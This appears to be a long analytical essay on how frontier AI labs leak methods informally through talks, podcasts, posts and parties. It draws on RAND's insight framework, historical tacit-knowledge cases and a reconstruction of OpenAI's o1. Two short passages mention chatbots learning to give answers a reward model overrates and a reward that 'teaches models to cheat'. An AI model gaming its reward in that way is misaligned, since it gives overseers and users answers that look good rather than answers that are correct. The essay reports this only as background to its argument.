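# Informal disclosure of frontier AI methods through talks, podcasts and social media

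## What leading AI labs disclose informally, and why it matters

Informal disclosure is information about an AI lab's methods that gets out through speech, interviews, posts or social contact rather than through a paper, a product document or theft. Staff at leading labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google give talks, appear on podcasts, post online and meet rivals socially, mostly in San Francisco. Followers (developers trying to match the leading labs' capabilities) can hear or read much of this, and they have more reason to listen as the labs publish less of their research.

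A post from November 2025 is a typical example. Just after Google released Gemini 3, Oriol Vinyals, a co-lead of the Gemini project, wrote that the secret behind the model was simply better pretraining and better post-training. Vinyals added that the gain from version 2.5 to 3.0 was as big as any the team had seen, with "No walls in sight!", and that post-training was "still a total greenfield".

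In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, while software adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce its errors. Post-training covers everything the developer does to the model afterwards. An important part of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. None of this was secret, since Vinyals had said on a Google DeepMind podcast a year earlier that training consists of pretraining followed by reinforcement learning, according to Wallstreetcn's *Google Gemini head explains* (2024).

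Vinyals openly contradicted a popular belief that larger pretraining efforts had stopped producing gains. A lab undecided about its next big pretraining run now knew that a well-equipped rival had improved its pretraining and got a large gain, but not how. Kellogg (2025), an outsider posting on Bluesky, concluded that Gemini 3 was "a much larger model", and paired Vinyals's post with an analysis linking the size of openly downloadable models to their accuracy. But Vinyals's comments on pretraining don't include the model's size, and better data could also produce a large gain.

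Hints can also conflict. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's head of research, expected pretraining to hit diminishing returns in 2025, according to the summary of Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*. This is compatible with the statement about Google if Google spent much more, but the remarks don't show whether it did.

Many of the best-known cases concern reasoning models, which are language models trained to write a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI presented one called o1 in September 2024, and Dan Roberts of OpenAI explained it in a 2025 talk, transcribed in Chinese as *九年內實現AGI* (2025). Roberts showed two charts of scores on a mathematics test. The first showed scores rising with the amount of computation ("compute") OpenAI spent on training, as anyone who trains models would expect. The second showed scores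 rising with the compute the model spent while answering, and OpenAI thought this chart important enough to print on T-shirts. In June 2025, Lambert told an engineering conference in *A Taxonomy for Next-Generation Reasoning Models* (2025) that o1 and the models of the Chinese lab DeepSeek had established that reinforcement learning in training and extra compute at answering time work well together.

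### The channels

Conference and university talks are the most formal channel. An employer can check a speaker's slides beforehand, but not the answers to audience questions. Industry events also give attendees time to talk between sessions. Video may preserve the talks, but nobody transcribes these conversations. Sequoia Capital's *AI Ascent 2026* (2026) describes a one-day event in San Francisco in April 2026 with more than 150 founders and researchers, including Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Boris Cherny of Anthropic.

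Podcast interviewers have an hour or more to press a point. In the episode *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Dwarkesh Patel and Anthropic's chief executive discussed how the rule that scale brings improvement applies when labs rely heavily on reinforcement learning, and whether Anthropic was buying too little compute. Guests also talk about labs other than their own. According to Web Directions' summary, *IMO/IOI Gold, OpenAI o3/GPT-5, and Cursor Composer*, Ashvin Nair of the coding-tool company Cursor discussed OpenAI's past strategy of building a single general-purpose model. The same summary describes reinforcement learning as a "peaky" tool that generalizes poorly beyond the tasks in its training, so developers have to include economically useful tasks in that training. A lab trying to catch up could use that information immediately.

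Social media posts are shorter than talks or podcasts, and they reach rival engineers at the same time as everyone else. The Vinyals post is typical in that it celebrates a product and also reveals something to competitors.

The last channel is private conversation at parties, in shared houses and at meetups. It leaves the least trace, so most of the evidence about it is testimony. Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026) describes a picnic in October 2026 at which people from AI startups, large technology companies, research nonprofits and activist groups discussed how to prevent an AI-driven catastrophe. Nothing suggests that anyone shared training methods there, but the guest list shows how freely people from different organizations mix.

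Within any of these channels, it matters whether the employer approved the disclosure and whether the speaker intended it. The Transcript Desk's *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next* records an approved and deliberate disclosure, in which Google's Logan Kilpatrick interviews Vinyals and a fellow leader of Gemini, Koray Kavukcuoglu. An employer can approve an interview but can hardly approve every sentence in it. According to Roberts's host, Roberts had kept a coming move from the investment firm Sequoia to OpenAI secret until a colleague mentioned it in passing on stage at Sequoia's own event. That disclosure concerned staffing and did no great harm, but a detail about a training run could slip out the same way.

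Some unapproved disclosure is deliberate. In November 2026 the news site Axios published a report on safety disputes inside OpenAI and Anthropic, based on more than two dozen interviews with anonymous sources (Wright, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders*). About a month earlier, OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers over accusations of sharing confidential material (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material*). Researchers can also disclose protected information unintentionally. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study from the research organization RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) describe elicitation, an intelligence technique for drawing information out of a target through seemingly innocent conversation. They think AI researchers are especially open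 to it because the field's culture favours open discussion and researchers may not know which technical details their employer regards as protected.

### Four levels of content

Remarks also differ in how much they reveal. The table shows four levels of disclosure, using a simplified reasoning model as an example.

| Level | What the listener learns | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | Someone has achieved a result | A language model can solve much harder problems if it works through them at length |
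| Direction | The general approach | Reinforcement learning with a reward for correct final answers |
| Recipe | The steps, data and main settings that carry the direction out | Which problems to train on, in what order, with what grader and for how long |
| Fine settings and tacit knowledge | Exact values, and skill that people have but cannot fully write down | Recognizing early that a training run is going wrong, and knowing what to change |

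In this scheme, a hint is a remark that conveys the first level and perhaps some of the second. We can call the first level "proof of possibility". It can change a follower's behaviour without containing any technique, because the follower learns that the search is worth continuing. The Vinyals post offers proof of possibility and a very broad direction. Roberts's two charts go a little further, since they identify two quantities that a developer can increase and show that increasing either one improves results, but they are still far from a recipe.

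### Algorithmic insights and how they escape

RAND calls what is at risk an algorithmic insight. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define this as a novel technique, method or piece of design know-how that materially improves the efficiency, performance, deployability or similar desirable features of AI systems. The definition covers both the idea and its practical implementation. It excludes model weights, raw datasets and chips, as well as general knowledge that is already public, unless a lab has packaged that knowledge into a proprietary implementation. Insights can concern training (a new model architecture, a better way to clean data), post-training (a reinforcement-learning method) or running the finished model (a trick that makes answers cheaper). Three of the four levels in the table clearly fit this definition. Proof of possibility is a borderline case, because the bare fact that something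 worked is not yet a technique, and a security programme built around techniques could easily miss it.

How easily an insight gets out depends partly on its size, how many employees have access to it, and the medium in which it is held. A tuning trick may take a few sentences to explain, whereas a complete training pipeline can run to tens of thousands of lines of code, too much to convey in conversation. The more employees who need an insight for their work, the more people can accidentally disclose it. The same training recipe can exist as code, as internal documents and as knowledge in its developers' heads, and securing the code and documents does not stop developers from sharing what they know.

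Observability, the last of the four, is whether outsiders can detect the insight from the product or other external signals. In RAND's example, the concept of a reasoning model is easy to notice, while a subtle training trick may leave no visible sign. If customers can already see that a model reasons at length, an employee who confirms it reveals little. But if the product shows no sign of the insight, outsiders may learn of it only through an employee's remark, theft, or hiring someone who knows it.

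Transferability and shelf life affect an insight's value to whoever obtains it more than they affect how it gets disclosed. A transferable insight works across many kinds of model and hardware. Shelf life can be weeks or years, depending on how soon the field moves past the technique and how soon someone else finds it independently, so a hint about something that three other labs will discover next month is worth almost nothing.

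Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong correlation between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to defend. Their example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. The mechanism is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call or, as experts at their workshop attested, a casual conversation at a party. The researchers also stress that someone who learns the idea still needs the compute, data and engineers to use it.

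### What a few weeks of lead are worth

A lab that finds something alarming in a new model can spend three months investigating and keep its lead if its nearest rival is a year behind. If the rival is only three weeks behind, the same investigation lets a developer who may be less careful take the lead. Anything that shortens the lag between a leading lab's result and a follower's comparable one therefore also shortens the pause that a careful leader can take. Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, and that a coordinated slowdown need not cost developers their commercial advantage or the United States its lead. According to the summary by Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the second essay in the series adds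 that the American advantage over China is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, an argument that depends on the advantage lasting through the delay.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also proposes, as a principle for legislation, a speed limit on AI that improves AI. After training a new frontier model, a lab would wait before using it to help build the next. The recommended wait is 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). If informal disclosure helps a follower produce a comparable model 60 days sooner, the leading lab's lead shrinks by the length of the shortest recommended wait.

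Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. At that rate, 60 to 90 days of algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed for the same result by roughly 16 to 23 percent. The reduction is probably larger now. In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

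The wait is an imperfect measure of lead, because a lab keeps doing research while it waits. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. In the forecast, a 60-day wait after each frontier model delayed superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by 126 days in total, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The delays are short because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. Each 60-day wait therefore sets the leader back by less than 60 days, so a leak that gives a follower a full 60 days of progress could hurt the leader more than the wait does.

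Anthropic has so far adopted 14 days for itself, and has separately delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) calls the 14-day promise hopelessly inadequate. The Straits Times attributes the gap between 14 days and 60 to pressure from investors and the AI race. If that reading is right, labs already limit their caution to a matter of weeks, and a hint that saves a competitor only a few weeks is significant.

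This does not make silence the right policy, because open talk lets scientists test and extend one another's ideas. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues decline to say which insights labs should protect and which they should share. Amodei counts on other companies to adopt safety techniques once a lab publishes them, and on detailed risk analyses to improve public oversight. Informal talk can serve the same ends faster, or against a lab's wishes. The anonymous employees in the Axios report, for example, were worried that their companies' internal systems were becoming too powerful ever to release safely. But the same remark often contains both useful and sensitive information. A researcher who warns that a certain kind of reward teaches models to cheat also tells competitors which reward the lab is using.

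## Theory: how a hint saves research effort, and what it cannot carry

A competitor who hears a hint can skip some of the approaches that failed for the leading lab. The time this saves depends on how many approaches the competitor would otherwise have tried, how long each trial takes, and how much work remains after finding the right one.

### A search with ten directions

Suppose a follower wants to match a rival's result and can think of ten directions. Exactly one works, and each is equally likely to be the right one. If a single team tests them in turn and each test takes six weeks, finding the right direction takes 5.5 tests on average, or 33 weeks.

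Now an employee of the leading lab says something on a podcast that narrows the ten directions to two. If the hint is correct, the team needs one or two tests, or 1.5 on average, which takes 9 weeks. If it is wrong, the team wastes two tests and then needs another 4.5 on average to search the other eight directions, for a total of 6.5 tests, or 39 weeks. Compared with having no hint, the team saves 24 weeks if the hint is correct and loses 6 if it is wrong.

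This means the follower doesn't have to trust the hint very much. If the hint is correct with probability *p*, the average search takes 39 − 30*p* weeks, which equals the original 33 when *p* is 0.2. That is also the probability that two directions chosen at random would include the right one. Following the hint only changes the order of the tests, and when all ten directions are equally likely, every order takes the same time on average. Any hint that beats chance therefore shortens the search on average, and one that is right half the time shortens it to 24 weeks.

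The result assumes that the team moves on after two failures. If it repeats both tests before giving up on the hint, a wrong hint stretches the search to 51 weeks, and the hint has to be right about 43 percent of the time to break even. Persisting with a wrong hint is a real risk, since some of the hints about OpenAI's o1 were misleading. Remarks about dead ends also help. If a researcher mentions over dinner five things that didn't work, five candidates remain and the average search falls to 18 weeks.

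The saving changes a great deal with the follower's resources and with the work that comes after the search:

| Situation | Average time without a hint | With a correct hint | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| One team, testing in turn | 33 weeks | 9 weeks | 24 weeks (73%) |
| Five teams in parallel | 9 weeks | 6 weeks | 3 weeks (33%) |
| Ten teams in parallel | 6 weeks | 6 weeks | None |
| One team, then a 40-week build | 73 weeks | 49 weeks | 24 weeks (33%) |
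| One team whose tests miss the right direction half the time | 93 weeks | 21 weeks | 72 weeks (77%) |

A rich follower with ten teams can test every direction at once and find the right one in six weeks. A hint cuts the work from 60 team-weeks to 12 and saves most of the compute bill, but the follower doesn't finish any sooner.

When a long build follows the search, the hint still saves 24 weeks, but that is a smaller share of the project. To a leading lab that measures its lead in weeks, the number of weeks saved matters more than the share.

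The last row is probably the most realistic, because a correct direction can fail through a software bug, poor data or too little compute. A team that misses the right answer half the time may have to go through its whole list more than once. The hint then saves three times as much time, provided the team trusts it enough to keep retrying the same two directions. If the team tries each of the two once and then works through the other eight before coming back, it needs 69 weeks instead of 21.

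Proof of possibility also matters most when tests are unreliable. Suppose the team began by thinking there was an even chance that one of its ten directions would work. Each pass through the list takes 60 weeks. After one fruitless pass, the team should put the chance at one in three, and after a second, at one in five. Many managers would have stopped funding the work by then. If the team knows a rival has succeeded, it can conclude that it made a mistake somewhere or left the right direction off its list, and try again.

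In practice, researchers rank their ideas rather than starting with ten equally likely ones. If the follower already ranks the right direction first, a hint saves no tests, but it may still give the follower the confidence to commit to an expensive training run.

### Lasers that didn't work

The model treats all the work after the search as a fixed number of weeks. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) examines what that work involves by tracing how British laboratories learned to build the TEA laser, a gas laser that operates at atmospheric pressure. At that pressure, an electrical discharge tends to collapse into an arc. The inventors, at a Canadian defence laboratory, prevented this by using pulses too short for an arc to build up. They had a working laser in 1968, but it stayed classified until they announced it in early 1970.

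The TEA laser suited Collins's study because it was small and fairly cheap, and because anyone could see whether it worked. Someone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built TEA lasers or were trying to, and interviewed people at all of them. He then did the same at the five North American laboratories that had helped the technique reach Britain.

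Most of the British scientists first heard of the laser from a short note in *New Scientist*. The note showed them that the laser could work, which was useful to know because its inventors had persevered despite being told, in writing and in speech, that the principle could not work. Fuller articles came later, but nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried and the literature was by then considerable.

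Part of the trouble was that scientists deliberately withheld details. A scientist at the inventing laboratory said that an article contains "always enough to show that you've done it", but never enough to let anyone else do it. Scientists rarely refused a visitor, but many answered questions without volunteering anything, and one claimed to have told "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". A visitor who didn't know what to ask could easily miss the important details.

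Often the source laboratory didn't know which details were important either. In a later *Q&A* with Physics Today, Collins gave the example of a heavy capacitor that feeds current to the laser's top electrode. People working from a circuit diagram naturally put it on the bench, which made the connecting lead too long. A long lead has a high inductance, meaning it resists rapid changes in current, so the laser wouldn't fire. People who had visited a working laser built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

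Missing knowledge could also make the job look harder than it was. One source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes, which gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. One laboratory found the electrodes impossible to make. Another filed them roughly to shape using templates, and an American laboratory used lengths of aluminium banister rail, both with complete success. Collins estimated that cooperation could have saved one laboratory perhaps six months and £2,000. The missing know-how can therefore sometimes be put into a few words, such as that banister rail is good enough.

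The laboratories that succeeded did so through visits, telephone calls and exchanges of staff. In four of the twelve transfers of knowledge that Collins mapped, someone spent an extended period at the source laboratory. Every source had a working laser, and two attempts to learn from a person who had all the particulars but had never built one failed. This suggests that an AI engineer who repeats what a friend at a leading lab said can pass on a research direction, but probably not the skill to pursue it. A podcast has much the same limit as a journal article, because the listener can't inspect anything or ask a follow-up question. Two people who have both trained large models can convey more in private conversation, which may be one reason meetings measurably affect the spread of ideas in other fields.

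The delay can last much longer than it did with lasers. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, describes Russian measurements of sapphire's quality factor, which indicates how slowly vibrations die away. Western researchers first managed to repeat them in 1999, about 20 years later, and Collins attributes at least some of the delay to missing tacit knowledge.

These cases don't prove that written instructions can never be enough. Collins acknowledged that a laboratory could reinvent the laser without any help, and that a new, experimental field was unusually good for showing the limits of written instructions. A later article gave scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, but an American laboratory that decided to follow it still began by telephoning its authors.

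### Copying a bomb from a description

Nuclear weapons are a more extreme test, because in one case spies passed on far more than a hint. MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* includes a study with Graham Spinardi, first published in 1995. It combines the history of the first atomic bomb, interviews with nearly fifty current or retired weapons laboratory staff, and the record of later national programmes.

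The American physicists underestimated how much work remained once they had the idea for the bomb. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who would direct the Los Alamos laboratory, thought that about six physicists could probably solve the theoretical problems. The basic idea was in place by April 1943, but the laboratory still grew to a technical staff of about 3,000, many of whom worked on engineering problems such as casting explosives without cracks or bubbles.

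In 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The Soviet team decided to copy it and needed four years, slightly longer than the original project. With the leaked information, the team was confident enough to pursue fewer approaches in parallel than the Americans had, but it still had to repeat the calculations and experiments and build an industry to supply the parts. This resembles the case of the ten teams, in which a hint saves resources rather than time. The comparison is loose because nobody knows how long the Soviet Union would have taken without Fuchs.

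Britain also set out to copy the American bomb, with help from scientists who had worked on it, and took five years. The scientists could list the components and explain the principle, but none of them knew, for example, how to make a crucible that molten plutonium wouldn't corrode. The explosive castings shrank unevenly, and the team ended up filling the gaps with adhesive tape.

The British atomic test of October 1952 influenced France by proving what was possible, even though it revealed nothing about how to build a bomb. Many people in France had thought that only a superpower could build one. The test undermined that belief, and the French government committed itself to a weapons programme in 1954.

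The study acknowledges weaknesses in this evidence. The programmes also had to produce plutonium or enriched uranium, and they differed in urgency and funding, so their length is a poor measure of how hard the design was. Many of the designers interviewed opposed a ban on nuclear tests, which gave them a reason to stress personal judgement, since it depends on testing. But designers who supported a ban also thought judgement was important.

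Other evidence suggests that tacit knowledge is less of an obstacle. The first nuclear tests outside the United States all seem to have worked, so capable teams could evidently recreate the missing skills. Three of the four countries that followed the United States from atomic to hydrogen bombs also made that step faster than the Americans had. Tacit knowledge may therefore matter most for beginners. If the same is true of AI, a lab that has already trained several large models needs much less than a newcomer does to use a hint.

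Mackenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, also accept that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude device fairly quickly. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes an American experiment in which three young physicists, all new to the subject, produced a credible weapon design from unclassified sources. But they worked only on paper, and most of the trouble in the national programmes came during construction.

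The laser and bomb cases don't settle how much tacit knowledge matters in software. As MacKenzie points out, a program is much easier to copy than a skill. Code also records exact settings that a circuit diagram leaves out. This makes code theft especially damaging, but it doesn't help a follower who has only heard a remark and has no code to copy.

Software doesn't remove the need for judgement either. American weapons designers had programs with 100,000 to a million lines of code and some of the world's fastest computers, but they still relied on experience to judge which results to trust. New designers took about five years to become useful. One interviewee tried and failed to write a classified textbook containing everything a designer needs to know.

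However, those programs only approximated explosions that the designers could seldom test. An AI developer can measure the trained model directly and repeat small experiments quickly and cheaply, so lost know-how should be easier to rebuild. The largest training runs are an exception because they cost too much to repeat often, so experience is probably most valuable there.

### Why rivals help each other

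Employers in some industries let their engineers help competitors because they expect help in return. The best-known evidence comes from American minimills, which make steel from scrap. Von Hippel (1988) interviewed managers at eleven of these firms, mostly by telephone, for *Cooperation Between Rivals*, a study first published in 1987. The firms were the four largest in the industry, six chosen at random, and Quanex, which other firms had identified as an exception.

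All the firms except Quanex, which said it had nothing to learn from the others, routinely traded know-how, sometimes with direct rivals. Some trained a competitor's workers for free or sent people to help it set up unfamiliar equipment. Typically, an engineer with a problem would call someone he had met at a conference. That person kept quiet if he judged the information vital to his own firm, but helped if it was merely useful and the caller seemed likely to know something worth having in future. Nobody kept count of favours, but engineers felt a strong obligation to return them.

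To explain this, von Hippel used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by exploiting the other, although both do better if they cooperate than if neither does. Suppose that two firms each have one piece of know-how that the other lacks. Let *R* be what a firm earns from a piece of know-how that both firms have, and Δ*R* the extra it earns by being the only one of the two to have it. The outcomes are then:

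- If both share, each earns 2*R*.
- If neither shares, each earns *R* + Δ*R*.
- If only one shares, it earns *R*, and the firm that only listens earns 2*R* + Δ*R*.

Over many rounds, two firms earn more by trading than by staying silent if *R* is larger than Δ*R*. If *R* is 10 and Δ*R* is 4, each firm earns 20 when both trade and 14 when both stay silent. If Δ*R* is 15 instead, each still earns 20 when both trade, but 25 when both stay silent.

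Aerospace engineers described behaviour that fits the model. They normally exchanged know-how freely, but when an important government contract was coming up, they stopped until it was awarded, because a rival would not have time to work out the same thing independently.

Frontier AI looks more like the period before the contract, at least for techniques that give a lab several months' advantage. Short-lived tricks have a small Δ*R*, so a lab loses little by trading them. If AI engineers judge the value of know-how as well as steel engineers did, most of what they trade will have modest value.

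Engineers will sometimes misjudge what to share. One minimill earned an extra $140 a ton because it alone could roll a particular shape, until its production staff explained the method to a competitor at an industry meeting, which infuriated the sales department. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues want AI organizations to weigh an insight's value and its potential for misuse against the cost of protecting it. An engineer in the middle of a conversation can roughly guess the value, but can hardly estimate the potential for misuse or the cost of protection.

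Schrader (1990) tested von Hippel's explanation on a much larger sample in the working paper *Informal Technology Transfer Between Firms*. Schrader sent questionnaires to 477 technical managers in specialty steel and minimill companies and received 294 usable replies. In the previous year, 83 percent of respondents had given technical information to someone at another steel firm.

Schrader asked half of the managers to describe the last request they had granted, and the other half to describe the last one they had refused. Comparing the two groups showed which factors affected the decision, without relying on the managers' own explanations. Expecting information in return had the largest effect. Managers were also more willing to help colleagues with strong technical knowledge, and to give information that the other firm could easily get elsewhere. They were less willing when the firms competed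 directly or the information was important to their own company. Even so, about 29 percent of the transfers probably went to competitors. Friendship made no significant difference, although it may well have determined whom people asked for information.

Companies that took part in the trading also did somewhat better economically. This is weak evidence that trading helps, since the correlation was only 0.19 and relied on managers' ratings of their own firms. Successful companies may simply attract more trading partners.

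### When one side only listens

The steel engineers answered a particular person, who would then owe them a favour, whereas a podcast guest speaks to everyone, including follower labs that never disclose anything themselves. In the first example of von Hippel's game, the lab that talks earns 10 and the one that only listens earns 24. Steel firms could discourage listening without sharing, because word of uncooperative behaviour spread quickly. Managers also described a norm against passing information to a third firm, though they could refer that firm to the original source. A lab can't exclude one rival from a public talk, and the audience is free to repeat what it hears.

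AI researchers can be more selective about whom they tell in private. If they behave like Schrader's managers, they will favour people who know something useful, so private talk should mostly help labs already close to the frontier. A developer further behind has less to offer in return, so it depends more on public remarks and hiring.

A laboratory's openness also depends on the size of its lead. In Collins's study, the most advanced British laboratory was also the most open, apparently because it was too far ahead to fear the others much. Smaller laboratories worried that larger ones would take their ideas and move faster. A leading AI lab may likewise talk freely while it is well ahead, and stop when a rival is only a few weeks behind.

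If public talk brings no information in return, people must have another reason to do it. The motives of AI staff are harder to establish than those of the steel managers, but credit is an obvious one. When a lab stops publishing its methods, its researchers lose the usual way of showing what they have done, and a talk or a post partly replaces it. The early articles on the TEA laser were mainly claims to priority. Status also brings invitations, which can become a burden. One of the laser's inventors travelled 86,000 miles in the year after the announcement and had to halt development for that whole year because of requests for lectures and conference appearances.

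Labs have their own reasons to let employees discuss their work publicly. When Vinyals described post-training at Google as a greenfield, researchers could infer that much remained to be discovered there. Investors could infer from the reported lack of limits on progress that further spending would pay off. A hint is enough to impress both groups because neither needs to know the method.

Someone looking for a new job may have a reason to disclose more. Von Hippel suggests that engineers may help people at rival firms partly to become more employable, although giving away vital secrets would put off most employers. Schrader warned that managers' interests might not match their firms' so closely in industries where people change jobs often, though a pilot study in aerospace found similar trading patterns. In AI, a researcher who talks gets the credit and perhaps a better job offer, while the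 lab suffers most of the harm from a shorter lead. Employees who own shares in the lab have some reason to be discreet, but a single remark is unlikely to change the shares' value noticeably.

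## Case study: how outsiders worked out OpenAI's first reasoning model

OpenAI's o1 is a useful test of how much hints help, because many of the clues were public and outsiders published their guesses before other labs had matched the model. On 20 January 2025, 130 days after OpenAI released a preview of o1, two Chinese labs released reasoning models of similar ability. That order of events doesn't show that the clues helped them. Four questions make the claim easier to judge:

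- Did the hint come first? The follower must have been able to hear it before choosing a direction.
- Was it specific? A useful hint rules out approaches that a competent researcher would otherwise have tried.
- Does the follower credit it?
- Was there another route? The follower may have learned the same thing from a published paper, from the outputs of the rival's model or by hiring someone.

A hint that came too late can't have helped, however specific it was. A missing credit is much weaker evidence that a hint didn't help, because researchers cite papers but rarely record what they heard on a podcast. The hardest question to settle is whether a hint added anything to published work, because even when a paper already contains an idea, a hint can still help the follower pick out which of many papers to take seriously.

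### Clues before the release

Before joining OpenAI, Noam Brown built poker programs that beat top human players and led research on Cicero, Meta's program for the negotiation game Diplomacy. In February 2023, while still at Meta, he said in Imbue's podcast interview *Noam Brown, FAIR* (2023) that researchers were putting great effort into scaling up the training of language models, but "the inference cost is still fixed". Inference is the work a finished model does to produce an answer.

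The interview came 19 months before o1 and disclosed nothing about OpenAI's methods. But anyone who had heard it could guess what Brown would want to work on when he later moved to OpenAI, so the move itself was a clue.

By May 2024 Brown was investigating reasoning at OpenAI. In *Parables on the Power of Planning in AI*, a lecture at the University of Washington, Brown (2024) aimed to show how much search and planning had contributed to the best game-playing programs, and how the same research might improve machine learning more broadly. Search here means exploring possible continuations before choosing one.

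Brown's lecture drew on a 2021 paper by Andy Jones, a hobbyist who had trained programs to play Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. Jones found that, for each tenfold cut in training compute, a program could play equally well by using about 15 times as much compute to choose its moves.

Suppose a program needs a million units of compute for training and one unit for each move. At Jones's rate, a developer could train it with 100,000 units and use 15 on each move instead. That saves 900,000 units in training and adds 14 per move, so the total is lower until the program has made about 64,000 moves. Shifting compute from training to answering therefore makes sense for a few very hard problems, but it may not for a popular chatbot that answers billions of easy questions.

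The rate comes from a game whose rules determine exactly who has won. Most questions people ask a language model have no such rule for judging the answer, so the rate could be far less favourable there. The lecture gave listeners a reason to spend more compute on answers, but no method for making a language model use it well. Since Brown's examples came from games, a listener might also have concluded that OpenAI was building a tree search, in which a program explores many branching continuations and keeps the best.

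Few followers could have acted on the lecture before o1 came out. The university announced that it would not stream or record the talk, and a recording appeared only after the release.

### What OpenAI published with the model

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024), the accompanying post, said that a large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm had taught the model to use its chain of thought (its written intermediate steps) productively, and that the training was highly data-efficient. OpenAI (2024) repeated the point about reinforcement learning in the first sentence of its safety report on the model.

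The results made the direction worth pursuing. On AIME, a difficult American high-school mathematics exam, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved an average of 12 percent of the problems. The full o1, which OpenAI had not yet released, solved 74 percent with one attempt per problem.

OpenAI also published long samples of the model's raw reasoning, in which the model tried an approach, identified a mistake and started again. Ordinary users would see only a summary. OpenAI gave several reasons for hiding the raw reasoning, including competitive advantage.

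A competitor who read only these official documents already had proof that such a model was possible and a fairly clear direction to pursue. The informal clues can therefore get credit only for what they added.

The post also described methods that looked a lot like search and could mislead a hasty reader, though they were additions to the model made for particular tests. The 74 percent came from single answers, but OpenAI reported 83 percent when it took the most common answer among 64 attempts, and 93 percent when it ranked 1,000 attempts with a learned scoring function. For a programming contest, OpenAI generated many candidate solutions and used tests and another scoring function to choose which to submit. This selection raised the score from 156 points to 213.

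Some outsiders understood the main point at once. *what is o1; why is it a big deal?* (2024), a blog post from 17 September, called o1 the first production-grade model trained with "real RL", meaning reinforcement learning on the actual goal of solving problems. Developers had previously used reinforcement learning mostly to make chatbots give answers that people liked. A second model predicted what people would like, and if training went on too long, the chatbot learned to give answers that the second model overrated. This is less of a problem when training on mathematics, because correct answers are much harder to fake.

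### What the team added in talks and interviews

Brown, Ilge Akkaya and Hunter Lightman of the o1 team appeared in Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* on 2 October 2024. The host acknowledged that they could reveal only so much and asked for a general explanation of how o1 worked. Akkaya replied that OpenAI had trained it with reinforcement learning, which was already public in the post.

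Their recollections were more informative. The team had often discussed how to make a model backtrack and recognize its mistakes. Eventually they let it reason for longer, at least as a baseline, and it developed these abilities without a special mechanism. Lightman had spent much of the previous two and a half years trying to improve models at mathematics, partly with systems built for that purpose, and the new method beat all of them.

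This hinted that followers should start with the simple approach and postpone any methods designed to produce backtracking. Brown also told Sequoia Capital that Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind the Go program AlphaGo, worked well for Go but not for poker, while o1's way of using extra time was general. A listener could take that as a sign against tree search.

Brown also explained that extra reasoning helps most when a correct solution is hard to find but easy to recognize, as in Sudoku. This pointed to mathematics and programming as training material, since software can check the answers.

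The next day, three more researchers, El-Kishky, Ren and Parascandolo (2024), presented *Learning to Reason with LLMs* at an online event for OpenAI's user community. They repeated that error correction had emerged from reinforcement learning. Parascandolo showed slides from 2021 in which GPT-3, an older model, got a simple sum about bags of potatoes wrong until he asked it to think first. But such prompts were unreliable, and there was little text to learn from because people rarely write down their inner monologue. Reinforcement learning let the reasoning model develop its own inner monologue.

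Hongyu Ren was more specific about the training method. For o1-mini, a smaller and cheaper version of o1, OpenAI had increased the share of reasoning data in pretraining before applying the same reinforcement learning. Outsiders could conclude that increasing this share was worth trying, although Ren didn't say how much data OpenAI used or where it came from.

The speakers were more careful about failures and future plans. When a colleague at OpenAI asked which directions hadn't worked, one speaker said there were probably hundreds but named none. When someone asked about letting the model use tools to check its work, a speaker confirmed that tool use was coming but declined to say more.

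In an online video, OpenAI staff had also described an "Aha!" moment when they found that training a model with reinforcement learning on its own chains of thought worked even better than training it on reasoning written out by people. This suggested to outsiders that they might not need to pay experts to write thousands of worked solutions.

### Four ways to build it

By November 2024, Sasha Rush and Daniel Ritter of Cornell University had assembled the clues into a public lecture, *Speculations on Test-Time Scaling*. They listed their sources as discussions with experts, published research and rumours from social media. They quoted OpenAI's post, the video and a post by Brown, who wrote that he would have switched to search algorithms for poker much sooner if he had seen early on how much they helped.

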